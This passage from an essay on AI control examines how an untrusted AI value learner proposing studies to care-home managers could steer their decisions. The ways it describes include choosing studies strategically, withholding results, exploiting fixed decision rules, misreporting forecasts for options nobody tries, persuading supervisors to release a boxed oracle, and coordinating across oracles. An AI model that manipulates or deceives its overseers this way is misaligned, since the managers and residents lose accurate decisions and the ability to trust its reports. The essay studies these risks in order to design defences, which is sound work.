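where π is the proposer's design policy, meaning the probability that it picks each study given the record so far. To update, the managers compare this product under "want monitoring" with the same product under "don't want monitoring". The proposer chose each study by looking only at the record, so the π terms are identical on both sides and cancel. The decision to stop cancels for the same reason. If the questionnaires came back "no", "yes", "yes", the odds are 3/7 × 3/7 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, whether the proposer had always planned three copies or stopped because it was ahead. The managers don't even need to know what its policy was.

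A guarantee follows. The managers' probabilities are correct whatever policy produced the data, and they average back to 0.3. If the managers then make the best decision available at each probability, they can't expect to do worse than they would have done with no data:

E[loss from the best decision after the data] ≤ loss from the best decision now

The steering study only just satisfies this guarantee, because there are 30 mistakes per 100 services with or without its data. The guarantee only compares having the data with having none, so the proposer can still pick the study that helps the managers least.

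The managers' protection also depends on their knowing how outcomes arise, which is the P(y | z, x) in the formula. Suppose they believe that the nurse's question gets a false "yes" three times in seven, but the real figure is six in seven. They install sensors in 90 services out of 100, and 60 of those installations are mistakes. Iqbal and Rainforth note that the inequality still holds under the reader's own model of the data, but that does little for the residents. If the managers take the error rates from the learner's proposal, their protection depends on figures that the learner supplied.

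The cancelling also stops if the learner has information about the answer that the managers lack, because its choice of study then depends on z. Suppose it has read years of residents' letters that no manager opened, and can infer from them whether residents want sensors. If they do, the trial has a 90 per cent chance of returning a "yes" and the questionnaire 70 per cent. If they don't, the trial has a 10 per cent chance and the questionnaire 30 per cent. To make a "yes" more likely, the learner therefore proposes the questionnaire only when residents don't want sensors. Managers who take a "yes" from the questionnaire at face value raise their probability that residents want sensors to 0.5 and install them, when the correct probability is zero.

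More suspicious managers would also treat the proposal itself as evidence. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) points to research on persuaders whose choice of experiment can reveal what they privately know. Once the managers regard a questionnaire as a bad sign, a learner with bad news does better to propose the trial too, because of the one-in-ten chance of an error in its favor. Its choice then reveals nothing, but the managers get the better study. They can only reason this way if they have some idea of what the learner knows, which they may not have if it is a system that reads everything.

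Withholding data does more obvious damage. Suppose somebody runs two questionnaires but reports only one, choosing a "yes" if either produces it. The managers then hear "yes" 91 per cent of the time if residents want monitoring and 51 per cent of the time if they don't. If the managers believe there was only one questionnaire, they install sensors in 63 of 100 services and make the wrong decision in 38 of the 100, which is worse than running no study. Had they known about the second questionnaire, they would have put the probability that residents want monitoring at only 0.43 after hearing "yes".

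Kamenica and Gentzkow show that concealment makes no difference if the reader knows which study took place and can verify whatever the persuader claims about the result. The reader then knows there is a result and can take silence as bad news. In the loop, the staff hold the results, so the learner can conceal something only if the managers ask it to summarise the data, which they would do better to read themselves.

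### Readers who follow a rule of thumb

Finally, the guarantee requires the reader to make the best decision given what she believes. People often follow a fixed rule instead, and a proposer can then leave them worse off without hiding anything.

For example, the eager managers install sensors once the probability that residents want monitoring reaches 0.4. The proposer can offer them a study that always returns "yes" if residents want monitoring and returns "yes" nine times in fourteen if they don't. Per 100 services, the managers then install sensors in 30 + 45 = 75, and 45 of those installations are mistakes. With no study, they would have made 30 mistakes, all by not installing sensors where residents wanted them.

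Iqbal and Rainforth's concavity condition is that a rule is open to this kind of steering if some straight line between two points on the reader's loss curve passes above the curve. A study with two possible results moves the reader from the starting probability to one of two others, and the average loss afterwards is the height of the line between those two points, measured at the starting probability. For the eager managers, the loss rises steadily from 0 and jumps to 0.6 at a probability of 0.4. At their starting probability of 0.3, the curve is at 0.3, but the line from 0 to the top of the jump is at 0.45, which is the 45 mistakes in 100.

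Rules for deciding from a sample have similar weaknesses. *Optimal Sample Sizes and Statistical Decision Rules* (Patil and Salant, 2023) considers a persuader whose only choice is how much data the decision maker gets. Suppose 30 per cent of residents would accept a sensor, and the managers follow the majority of whomever they ask. They will choose sensors 30 per cent of the time if they ask one resident, 22 per cent if they ask three, and less than 3 per cent if they ask twenty-one. A proposer trying to get sensors installed will therefore recommend asking only one resident.

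Some fixed rules hold up better. In one of Iqbal and Rainforth's simulated drug trials, the experimenter may redesign the second half after seeing the results of the first. The regulator's test keeps the chance of a false finding of benefit at or below 2.5 per cent however the experimenter redesigns the trial.

A proposer could learn to exploit a rule, or just to satisfy it, through what Iqbal and Rainforth call usage-aware experimental design, which trains the design policy on what the reader will do with the data. In their simulation of the manufacturer and the sceptical consumer, a policy trained this way sent nearly all of its first five inspections to the zones the consumer suspected. A policy trained to settle the manufacturer's own doubts sent only 15 per cent there. Even when it had to use all 30 of its permitted inspections, that second policy had an average loss of 0.414, compared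 with 0.265 for the usage-aware policy.

This loss reflects the manufacturer's goals. This manufacturer wants the consumer to decide correctly, so looking where she is suspicious seems decent. But the same training would work with a loss that rewarded acceptance of every lot, good or bad. The method needs only a simulation of the reader that it can query, and each training run took about three minutes on one graphics processor. A value learner with a good model of the residents may well have a good model of the managers too.

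### How much a misaligned adviser leaves its reader

The managers did exactly as well with the steering study as they would have without it. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much better a reader could do when the adviser is an AI with its own goals. In their model, a user answers n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. The AI sees the right answers and wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. The user knows how the AI chooses its messages and correctly takes this into account when answering.

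Let R₀ be the number of answers the user would expect to get right with no help. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses the strategy that is best for itself, the user can expect to get at most

(n + R₀) / 2

answers right. Since guessing gets at least half of them right, this can never be more than 3/2 times R₀. A user with no idea of the answers, who would get 50 per cent, gets at most 75.

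The proof relies on a trick the AI can always use. The AI draws a second set of answers at random from what the user already believes, then shows the user the true set and the invented one without saying which is which. Wherever the two differ, the user considers each equally likely to be right and may as well answer "yes". This trick gets the AI a lot of "yes" answers, and its best strategy must get at least as many. The user loses a point for every wrong "yes", which limits the user's score.

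If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing, because the AI can apply the 3/7 trick to each question separately. This includes the care service, which has only one question. If the answers are related, a message that pushes the user towards "yes" on one question can reveal something about another. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six related questions, the user's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of about 1.26. The largest possible factor is therefore between that and 1.5, but its exact value is unknown. The gain in this example may be a reason for managers to have the learner study sensors, night checks and locked doors together, though one contrived example is weak evidence.

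### Getting the proposer to offer a better study

The managers can get better studies by announcing a stricter standard for installing sensors. Suppose they say they will install them only at a probability of at least 0.8. The proposer's best study then leads to installations in 37.5 services out of 100, and only 7.5 of those are mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a reader could force the persuader to reveal everything if she could commit to its least favourite action unless she was certain. In practice no study is always right, so managers who insisted on certainty would never install anything. Even with the 0.8 threshold, they would have to keep their word after a result of 0.7, when installing the sensors would be the better decision.

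The managers don't need that sort of resolve if they can choose a follow-up study themselves. A "yes" from the steering study leaves them at a probability of 0.5, where even a little more information is useful. If they then run the ordinary questionnaire, their right decisions rise from 70 in 100 to 82, though the questionnaire alone would not have improved their decisions. If the proposer expects the follow-up, it has to change its study so that the managers will still install sensors after a "yes" from the study and a "no" on the questionnaire. Its best option is a study whose "yes" raises the probability to 0.7. The managers then install sensors in 43 of 100 services and are right in 87. The questionnaire never changes a decision in this case, but the managers still have to run it.

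The managers could also adjust their response gradually as their belief changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit, and he would gain nothing if her response rose in a straight line with her belief. If the managers put sensors in 30 per cent of rooms at a probability of 0.3 and in 80 per cent at 0.8, every study leads to the same average number of sensors, so a proposer whose goal depends only on that number gains nothing by choosing one study over another. However, this approach puts the wrong arrangement in more rooms. Even after the trial that is right 90 per cent of the time, 17 rooms in 100 would have the wrong arrangement, compared with 10 if the managers chose the arrangement more likely to be right.

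Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose a rule for regulators that looks easier to live with. The regulator announces a minimum for how well its decisions must turn out on average, and approves any design that meets it:

E[welfare from the best decision after the data] ≥ V₀

The experimenter can otherwise design the trial as it likes. The regulator applies the same floor V₀ to every experimenter and doesn't need to know their aims or costs, which they would have reason to misreport. This approach suits an untrusted proposer, whose aims nobody knows.

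Without a floor on welfare, a drug company that can end its trial at any time will end it once the regulator is just indifferent, as the proposer did with its questionnaires. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest setting the floor at the welfare provided by a conventional fixed-size trial. They calculate, using figures from past drug trials that include a typical size of 300 patients and a cost of $41,000 per patient, that a company could meet this floor with about 48 per cent fewer patients on average, saving nearly $6 million. If the regulator instead raised the floor until the average trial was as large as the conventional one, welfare would rise by only 3.2 per cent.

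The company and the regulator both want to learn the drug's effect as cheaply as possible, so the best way to divide patients between the drug and the comparison treatment is the same for both. They conflict only because part of the company's profit doesn't depend on how well the drug works, which leads the company to give up on a failing drug later than the regulator would like and to stop earlier on a promising one. The floor only partly prevents this. In the paper's calculation, once a trial has passed about 530 patients, the company again stops as soon as the estimated effect is barely positive.

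In the care service, the managers could set the floor at 90 right decisions in 100, the same accuracy as the trial. The proposer's best study would then give a "yes" result whenever residents want monitoring and one time in seven when they don't. The managers would install sensors in 40 of every 100 services, compared with 34 after the trial, and all ten mistakes would be unwanted sensors. The proposer would still gain from the extra installations, but the managers would make as many right decisions as they would with the trial.

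To apply the floor, someone has to calculate before the study how good the resulting decisions will be. Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume that both sides start from the same probabilities, and suggest estimating them from earlier trials of similar drugs. The care service probably has no such record for a new question. It also needs the study's error rates. If the proposal gives the rate of false "yes" results as one in seven but the actual rate is three in seven, the study appears to meet the floor, but the managers install sensors in 60 services and make the right decision in 70.

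## What the written proposal can carry, and how to limit it

A learner can steer the managers just by naming one study instead of another, and most proposals would contain much more than a name. A proposal for a month's trial of sensors, for example, would explain why the question matters, describe the residents, set out the risks and predict the result. The managers would read all of this before deciding.

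### What a proposal does to its readers

Suppose the proposal truthfully mentions that eleven residents fell at night last year and that two of them lay on the floor until morning. The managers refuse the trial because a month seems too long, but reading the proposal has raised their probability that residents want monitoring from 0.3 to 0.5, so they install the sensors anyway. If the learner's goal was to get sensors installed, it has succeeded without any experiment. The managers' power to veto a proposal doesn't prevent it from changing their beliefs when they read it.

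Even a perfect box can't prevent the AI from persuading people through its written proposal, because the proposal is supposed to leave the box. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played an oracle and another played its supervisor. The oracle player surprisingly often persuaded the supervisor to release the oracle.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites evidence that language models persuade people by presenting a lot of relevant evidence, as a good proposal also does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an automated check rated 81 per cent of the AI systems' claims as accurate, but the factors that made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A manager who checks a few of a proposal's claims will probably find them correct, but that is weak evidence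 about the rest.

Proposals can also look better than they are without anyone intending it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers who saw only the written ideas rated the model's ideas 6.00 for effectiveness on average and the experts' 4.83. After the researchers had done the work, the averages were 4.13 for the model's ideas and 4.78 for the experts'. Newer models may do better, but the managers would be judging proposals before the work is done, which is when those reviewers overrated the model's ideas.

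### Counting the bits

A choice among n messages carries at most log₂ n bits. If humans list 16 experiments and the learner can name only one, its proposal carries at most 4 bits. Over 20 rounds, the learner can send up to 80 bits, enough to pick out one of about 10²⁴ sequences of proposals.

Small changes to the procedure increase the channel's capacity. If the learner may submit a shortlist of three from the same 16 experiments, it can send any of 560 messages, or 9.1 bits. If it also chooses the order, it can send any of 3,360, or 11.7 bits. If it can decide when to reply, it can send still more through its timing, so the system should release every answer at a fixed hour.

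A page of prose has about 3,000 characters. Computers usually store each character in 8 bits, or 24,000 bits in total, but English is predictable enough that the page carries roughly 3,000 bits of information. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* distinguishes in this way between the capacity of a channel and the information in the text that passes through it. By either count, the page carries hundreds of times as much as a choice from the list.

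The number of bits limits how many different messages the learner can send, but not how much harm one message can do. A single bit can tell the managers whether to install the sensors. A narrow channel is useful because people can inspect every possible message in advance. The managers can check 16 experiments in an afternoon, but not every page a learner might write.

### Choosing from a list that humans wrote

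Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list, and the designers exclude anything that might lead to the oracle's release. They can write the list item by item, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

The oracle then receives a reward that depends on its answer and on what happens afterwards. In one of their examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes in at rank r, the reward is

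R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. With 16 companies, the best choice earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the fifth best earns 0.73.

Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the reward be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its next answer, not the state of the world many questions later. An oracle that planned further ahead could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

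For the care service, the managers would write 16 studies and reward the learner for how much they learned from the one it chose. When a choice is hard to score alone, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also running a random alternative for comparison. Episodic reward has a drawback here, because some studies, such as the first of two questionnaires, are useful mainly as preparation for others. If the reward depends only on how much each study improves the decision, an episodic learner has no reason to choose these preparatory studies. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem.

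The arrangement is safe only if every study on the list is safe. Suppose each study has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous in a way that its authors missed. A list of 16 then has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a dangerous study. If the managers write a new list for each of 20 rounds, the chance that at least one list contains a dangerous study rises to 27 per cent. An honest learner might never pick the dangerous study, but under Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic assumptions, a dishonest one will find it.

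Safe items can also become unsafe in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second, there is no problem. If they can judge the halves only together, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message, and both gain when somebody reads the whole.

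The same difficulty arises if the managers try to get a longer list with little extra work. They might let the learner assemble a study from four groups of residents, four places for the sensors, four durations and four ways of asking for consent. These 16 parts give 256 possible studies, or 8 bits. But the managers have to check every combination, because sensors in bedrooms may be acceptable for residents who can switch them off and unacceptable for residents with dementia whose relatives consented for them.

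The list also contains only ideas that humans had. If residents want sensors in the corridors at night, and no manager thought of corridors, the learner cannot suggest them. The managers could add "none of these" to the list, which would raise its capacity from 4 bits to 4.09. If the learner chose that option, the managers would know to look for other ideas, but not which ones.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read it

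Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the counterfactual oracle, which can give long answers because it gains nothing from their effect on readers. Suppose the managers have designed a trial and want to know what share of residents will accept a sensor in it. A round would go like this:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast, o.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Say there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody will, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
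3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system switches it off. Only then do the managers read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, no human ever reads the forecast. Staff run the trial, and an automatic system compares the forecast with the true share, F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose average is highest when the oracle gives its true expectation. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Its average in the erased rounds is

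−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²

The oracle's forecast doesn't affect the first term, because nobody has read it. The second term reaches its maximum of zero when o equals E[F | E], the share that the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer. A message can cause the oracle's release only if somebody reads it, and the oracle gets no reward in those rounds, so causing its release no longer increases its reward.

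To show how this affects accuracy, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. Otherwise, it made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learnt only from the erased rounds, where its error fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the rounds where the public knew the prediction. Even with perfect counterfactual predictions, their formula makes every profitable company earn 30 per cent more than predicted in those rounds.

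The design relies on how the oracle's answers are scored. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes it as ordinary training on a random sample of the questions. The sample is drawn after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't behave well only on the questions that will be scored. But the essay disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are safe, because training may produce a system that aims at something other than accuracy in the current round, and a hostile party who gains control of the scoring data could determine what the oracle learns to say. Alex Turner objected in a comment that the scoring takes place in a physical system, which the oracle's output might affect.

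### Forecasting the studies that humans designed

A counterfactual oracle would be most useful to the managers for predicting the results of studies they write themselves. If a forecast is nearly certain, the managers have little to gain from running the study. An uncertain forecast is a reason to look more closely, though the result may be unpredictable only because the study is noisy.

The drawback is that staff must sometimes run a study whose forecast nobody has seen. Scoring the forecasts for all 16 studies would mean running all 16 after every erasure. Staff can instead pick one study at random, run it, and score only its forecast, which still gives the oracle a reason to forecast each one accurately. If erasures happen in one round out of ten, staff would run about ten such studies over 100 rounds.

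The managers also have to be willing to run any study they ask about. They can't get a properly scored forecast of what residents would do if staff disconnected the call buttons, because after an erasure somebody would have to disconnect them. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a medical treatment works.

Finished studies are a cheaper source of practice if the forecaster hasn't seen their results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the effects. The results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the forecast was the average effect in the other papers. For a yes-or-no outcome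 that 30 per cent of people choose, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.4 percentage points. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

Forecasts this good could let the care service run fewer experiments, but they don't establish what residents want. A forecast that 60 per cent will accept a sensor doesn't show whether they would accept it out of enthusiasm or politeness. The designers also can't tell from a record of finished studies what kind of oracle they have trained. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it can do equally well on such data, and their forecasts may start to differ only after people begin to read them.

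A counterfactual oracle can also go somewhat beyond the studies that humans have already written. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* describes a contest for questions to ask such oracles, in which the best entries asked what humans would have achieved by doing a piece of work themselves. The managers could ask what study a committee of nurses and residents would design if it had a month. If the oracle's answer were erased, the committee would have to meet for that month. Otherwise, the managers would get a full page of text immediately. The text's safety would depend on the oracle really predicting the committee, whereas the managers could check a 4-bit choice without trusting the oracle.

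### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle rewarded for answers that people do read can choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose 40 per cent of residents would accept a sensor if nobody saw a forecast. If the oracle announces 90 per cent, staff treat sensors as normal and 90 per cent of residents accept. If it announces 30 per cent, staff are apologetic and 30 per cent accept. Both forecasts are correct. For a single resident who accepts with probability p, the average squared error of a correct forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the high forecast and 0.21 for the low one. An oracle that maximises its score therefore announces 90 per cent because that outcome is easier to predict, even if it has no preference about sensors.

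A low-bandwidth oracle has this problem whenever giving an answer can make that answer the best one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle replies.

The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by answering 40 per cent, but Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this answer "describes the wrong world". Once the managers have read the forecast, they are no longer in the situation it was about. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, the company would have made 6 without a forecast, but it makes 7.8 when the network predicts 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

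How much this matters depends on who reads the forecast. If the managers see it but the staff and residents in the study don't, acceptance should stay close to 40 per cent, and the counterfactual answer roughly describes the real study. That answer is much less useful for predicting how content residents will be next year, after the managers have acted on the forecast.

Another way to remove the incentive is to change the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives one solution, which is to score an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the outcome's true distribution. Suppose two residents decide independently, each with probability p of accepting, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the corresponding resident accepts and 0 otherwise. For a forecast f, the expected value of (f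 − y₁)(f − y₂) is (f − p)², which is zero for any correct forecast. An oracle that minimises this expected value no longer prefers a forecast of 90 per cent to one of 30 per cent, but it still has to choose one of them.

Heitzig would take away that choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C. The rule selects the smallest C for which

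{f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} = C

so that whatever part of the answer a reader acts on, the resulting probability is one that the answer already allowed. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists.

If answers must be intervals and people react to them in a fairly orderly way, the interval runs from what would happen with no answer to where repeated asking would lead. Suppose 40 per cent of residents would accept with no announcement, announcing 40 per cent leads to 37 per cent acceptance, announcing 37 leads to 35, and so on down to 30. The oracle then reports "30 to 40 per cent". The interval leaves out 90 per cent, although that forecast would also come true. A broader version includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but "30 to 90 per cent" would not help the managers much. Both versions still influence the residents. Heitzig accepts this on the grounds that people consult an oracle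 to act on its answer.

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. Suppose the managers bring in extra night staff whenever the oracle puts the chance of a serious fall above one half, and the extra staff always prevent a fall that would otherwise happen. The fall then happens only when the forecast is one half or lower. Boeken and colleagues instead propose a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each decision. Here it would give a probability of zero with extra staff and one without them, which is correct whatever the managers do.

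Conditional forecasts suit a list of studies, since the oracle can predict what each study would find if the managers chose it. But the usual scoring rules can then reward lies about the options nobody chooses. Suppose 60 per cent of residents would be content with a guarantee of quick help and 5 per cent with sensors, and the managers pick the option with the higher forecast. If the oracle is honest, they pick the guarantee, and its average squared error for each resident is 0.24. If it claims that only 1 per cent would be content with the guarantee but forecasts sensors correctly, the managers pick sensors, and its error falls to about 0.05. The managers never try the guarantee, so they don't discover the lie. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules fail in general when forecasts affect outcomes. Their other solution, for forecasts that inform a decision, ties the oracle's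 score partly to how well the decision turns out. This seems doubtful for an untrusted learner, because it gives the learner a stake in the outcome.

### When there is more than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the managers to ask another oracle after an erasure, although that is the natural way to find out what the first one predicted. If the first oracle predicts that they will ask, its best forecast describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, rather than a world without forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think users are likely to repeat their questions anyway, perhaps in different words, and each repetition can bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove.

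Two organisations can cause the same problem without meaning to. In Rubi and Johannes's example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but accounts for people reading the other's. The only stable pair of forecasts is one that comes true when people read it, so the answers are self-fulfilling again. An oracle might also reason that similar systems elsewhere will choose as it does, and give up some accuracy in one answer so that all of them do better.

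A shared random draw that erases every oracle's answer on a topic at the same time would give some protection, but rival organisations would have to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes conclude that oracles would have to predict a world in which no oracles can exist, and nobody knows how to train them to do that. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a design in which erasures take place only inside the oracle's planning model. The managers would then not have to hide any real answers, but the forecasts would depend on the model correctly describing a world in which nobody reads them.

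A single care service can at least use one oracle for each question, refuse to repeat a question after an erasure, and keep its forecasts private.

### What the results tell the learner

Information also flows into the box. The learner is meant to find out about the residents from each result, but it may also find out who was on duty, how quickly staff respond and what the managers will approve. A narrow output channel doesn't limit this, because the learner can use a 4-bit choice to request a study that returns hundreds of pages of interviews.

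Mckernon and Shovelain, in *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* (2023), call limiting this flow "input boxing". They suppose that any action, such as escaping, requires some minimum amount of information about the surroundings, so an AI with less can't carry it out, however intelligent it is. They rely on a result in control theory that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system.

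The alignment researcher John Wentworth had considered a similar limit and found a counterexample in which a short password unlocks a long message, so a few bits of observation can be very useful. Mckernon and Shovelain reply that the password helps only if the AI can go on to read the message, and input boxing would prevent that too. This reply is weaker for a value learner, because it follows up what it has learnt by proposing another experiment. A learner built on a language model also starts out knowing much about people and care homes, so the managers can restrict only what it finds out about this building and these people.

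They can restrict some of that with little downside. Suppose staff ask three residents whether residents in general want monitoring, and each answer is independently right 70 per cent of the time. The learner starts from a probability of 0.3.

| What the managers report | Most it can carry, in bits | Expected information about monitoring, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each resident's answer, in order | 3 | 0.26 |
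| The number of "yes" answers | 2 | 0.26 |
| Only what the majority answered | 1 | 0.21 |

The number of "yes" answers is as informative about monitoring as the full list of answers, because who gave which answer doesn't matter. Reporting only the majority loses a fifth of the information. That loss wouldn't change the managers' decision in this case, but the learner would have a less accurate probability when it chose the next study.

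Other details are harder to leave out. If a popular nurse asked the questions, the learner needs that information, or it will count politeness as a wish to have sensors. If the managers changed the wording, it needs the new wording. In Vivalt's study, longer study plans were associated with more accurate forecasts, which suggests that a learner with less background will predict less accurately. A summary such as "the interviewer probably raised acceptance by about 20 points" might give the learner what it needs without naming anyone, but only if somebody knows the figure.

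The managers' decisions about proposals also tell the learner what they will accept, giving it up to 20 bits over 20 rounds if each answer is a simple yes or no. Written reasons would give it far more. An honest but mistaken learner would use them to correct itself, but a learner with an unrelated aim could use them to write proposals that pass. If a nurse writes that the study ignores corridors, her comment may be more useful than the study itself. She could send it to the designers, who would add the missing hypothesis without showing the learner her note. This is slower, and it works only if the designers read the notes they are sent.

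Another option is to delay the information the AI receives. Mckernon and Shovelain mention a proposal to let an AI act only on information at least 24 hours old, which would hamper it most where speed matters. Residents' views on sensors probably change slowly, so the managers could report results once a month and lose little except time. They could also start each round with a fresh copy of the learner and a short, human-written summary of earlier results. The copy wouldn't know how the managers reacted to earlier proposals, but it also couldn't notice anything in the old data that the summary left out.

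## What running the experiment does to people

Limits on what the boxed learner can write don't limit the effects of a study once staff carry it out, and those effects can include things the learner couldn't do itself. Suppose it chooses a three-month sensor trial from the managers' list. The staff then fit sensors in 20 rooms, give contractors keys, collect records of when residents sleep, and put fewer people on duty at night because the sensors now cover those rooms.

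### Effects that don't help to answer the question

A trial can change the managers' decision even if they learn nothing from it about what the residents want. The managers began with a threshold of 0.5 because unwanted sensors are as bad as missing ones. Suppose that removing the sensors and rehiring the night staff after the trial would be half as bad as a wrong decision. If p is the probability that residents want monitoring, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − p if the managers keep the sensors and p + 0.5 if they remove them. Keeping them is better whenever p is above 0.25. The managers started at 0.3, so they would keep the sensors even if the trial had not changed their estimate.

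A study can also affect the people who screen proposals. Yudkowsky argues that an AI has a default incentive to influence its programmers or users whenever reaching its goal involves them. For example, an AI with the goal of improving itself has an incentive to keep its programmers from interfering. A learner might propose that an experienced nurse spend three months interviewing residents, and she might be the person who usually objects to its proposals. An honest learner could also request her because she is good at interviews.

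The managers can remove the parts of a study that aren't needed to answer its question. The sensors can store their data on a card instead of using the network, the night staff can stay, and another nurse can do the interviews. The managers can't remove effects on the residents' wishes this way, because the study has to involve those wishes to measure them.

### Preferences that form as people answer

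Psychologists have found that people often form a preference when they are asked for it, instead of recalling one they already had. *Constructive Alignment* reviews this evidence and concludes that asking is itself an intervention. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, though the probabilities were identical. The preferences people express also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

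*Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports six experiments in which arbitrary numbers influenced what people would pay. Participants turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy a product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Those with higher digits named higher amounts. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, so the answers looked as if they came from stable preferences. However, a later study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found only very weak effects of this kind for ordinary goods.

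The order of questions can also affect people's answers. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 1,002 Americans said whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Of the half who answered about Clinton first, 50 per cent said he was, compared with 57 per cent of those who had just answered about Gore, whom people trusted more. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country, but the figure was 88 per cent among those who had first given their opinion of President Bush.

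Question order effects are common but not universal. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested two of them on 25,640 people in 12 countries. Both appeared where the researchers' theory predicted them, one also appeared in some countries where the theory didn't predict it, and education made no difference. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no effect among 874 Germans who answered questions about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe. So a manager can't assume that a standard correction for question order will work, but can easily ask half of the residents about falls before privacy and the other half about privacy before falls, and compare their answers.

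Even a single questionnaire might change what people do afterwards. Some individual studies report large effects. In one, cited in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, students who had answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12 per cent more exercise two months later. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. For something that 30 per cent of people do anyway, that is an increase of about 11 percentage points.

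Better trials have since reduced that estimate. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, or less than 3 points on the same scale. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In the largest of these six, nearly 40,000 people received a letter about bowel cancer screening, and half of them also received a questionnaire. So the managers probably needn't worry that one questionnaire will change how residents behave, but living with a sensor for three months is a much stronger intervention.

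Choosing an item seems to change how much people like it, but psychologists overestimated this effect for half a century. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's down. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. For example, a resident's settled opinion might be 6 out of 10 for sensors and 8 for the call button, with her ratings varying a little from day to day. If she happens to rate both at 7 one day, she will probably choose the button, and the next time she will rate them 6 and 8 on average. Her ratings move two points apart only because the first ones were off.

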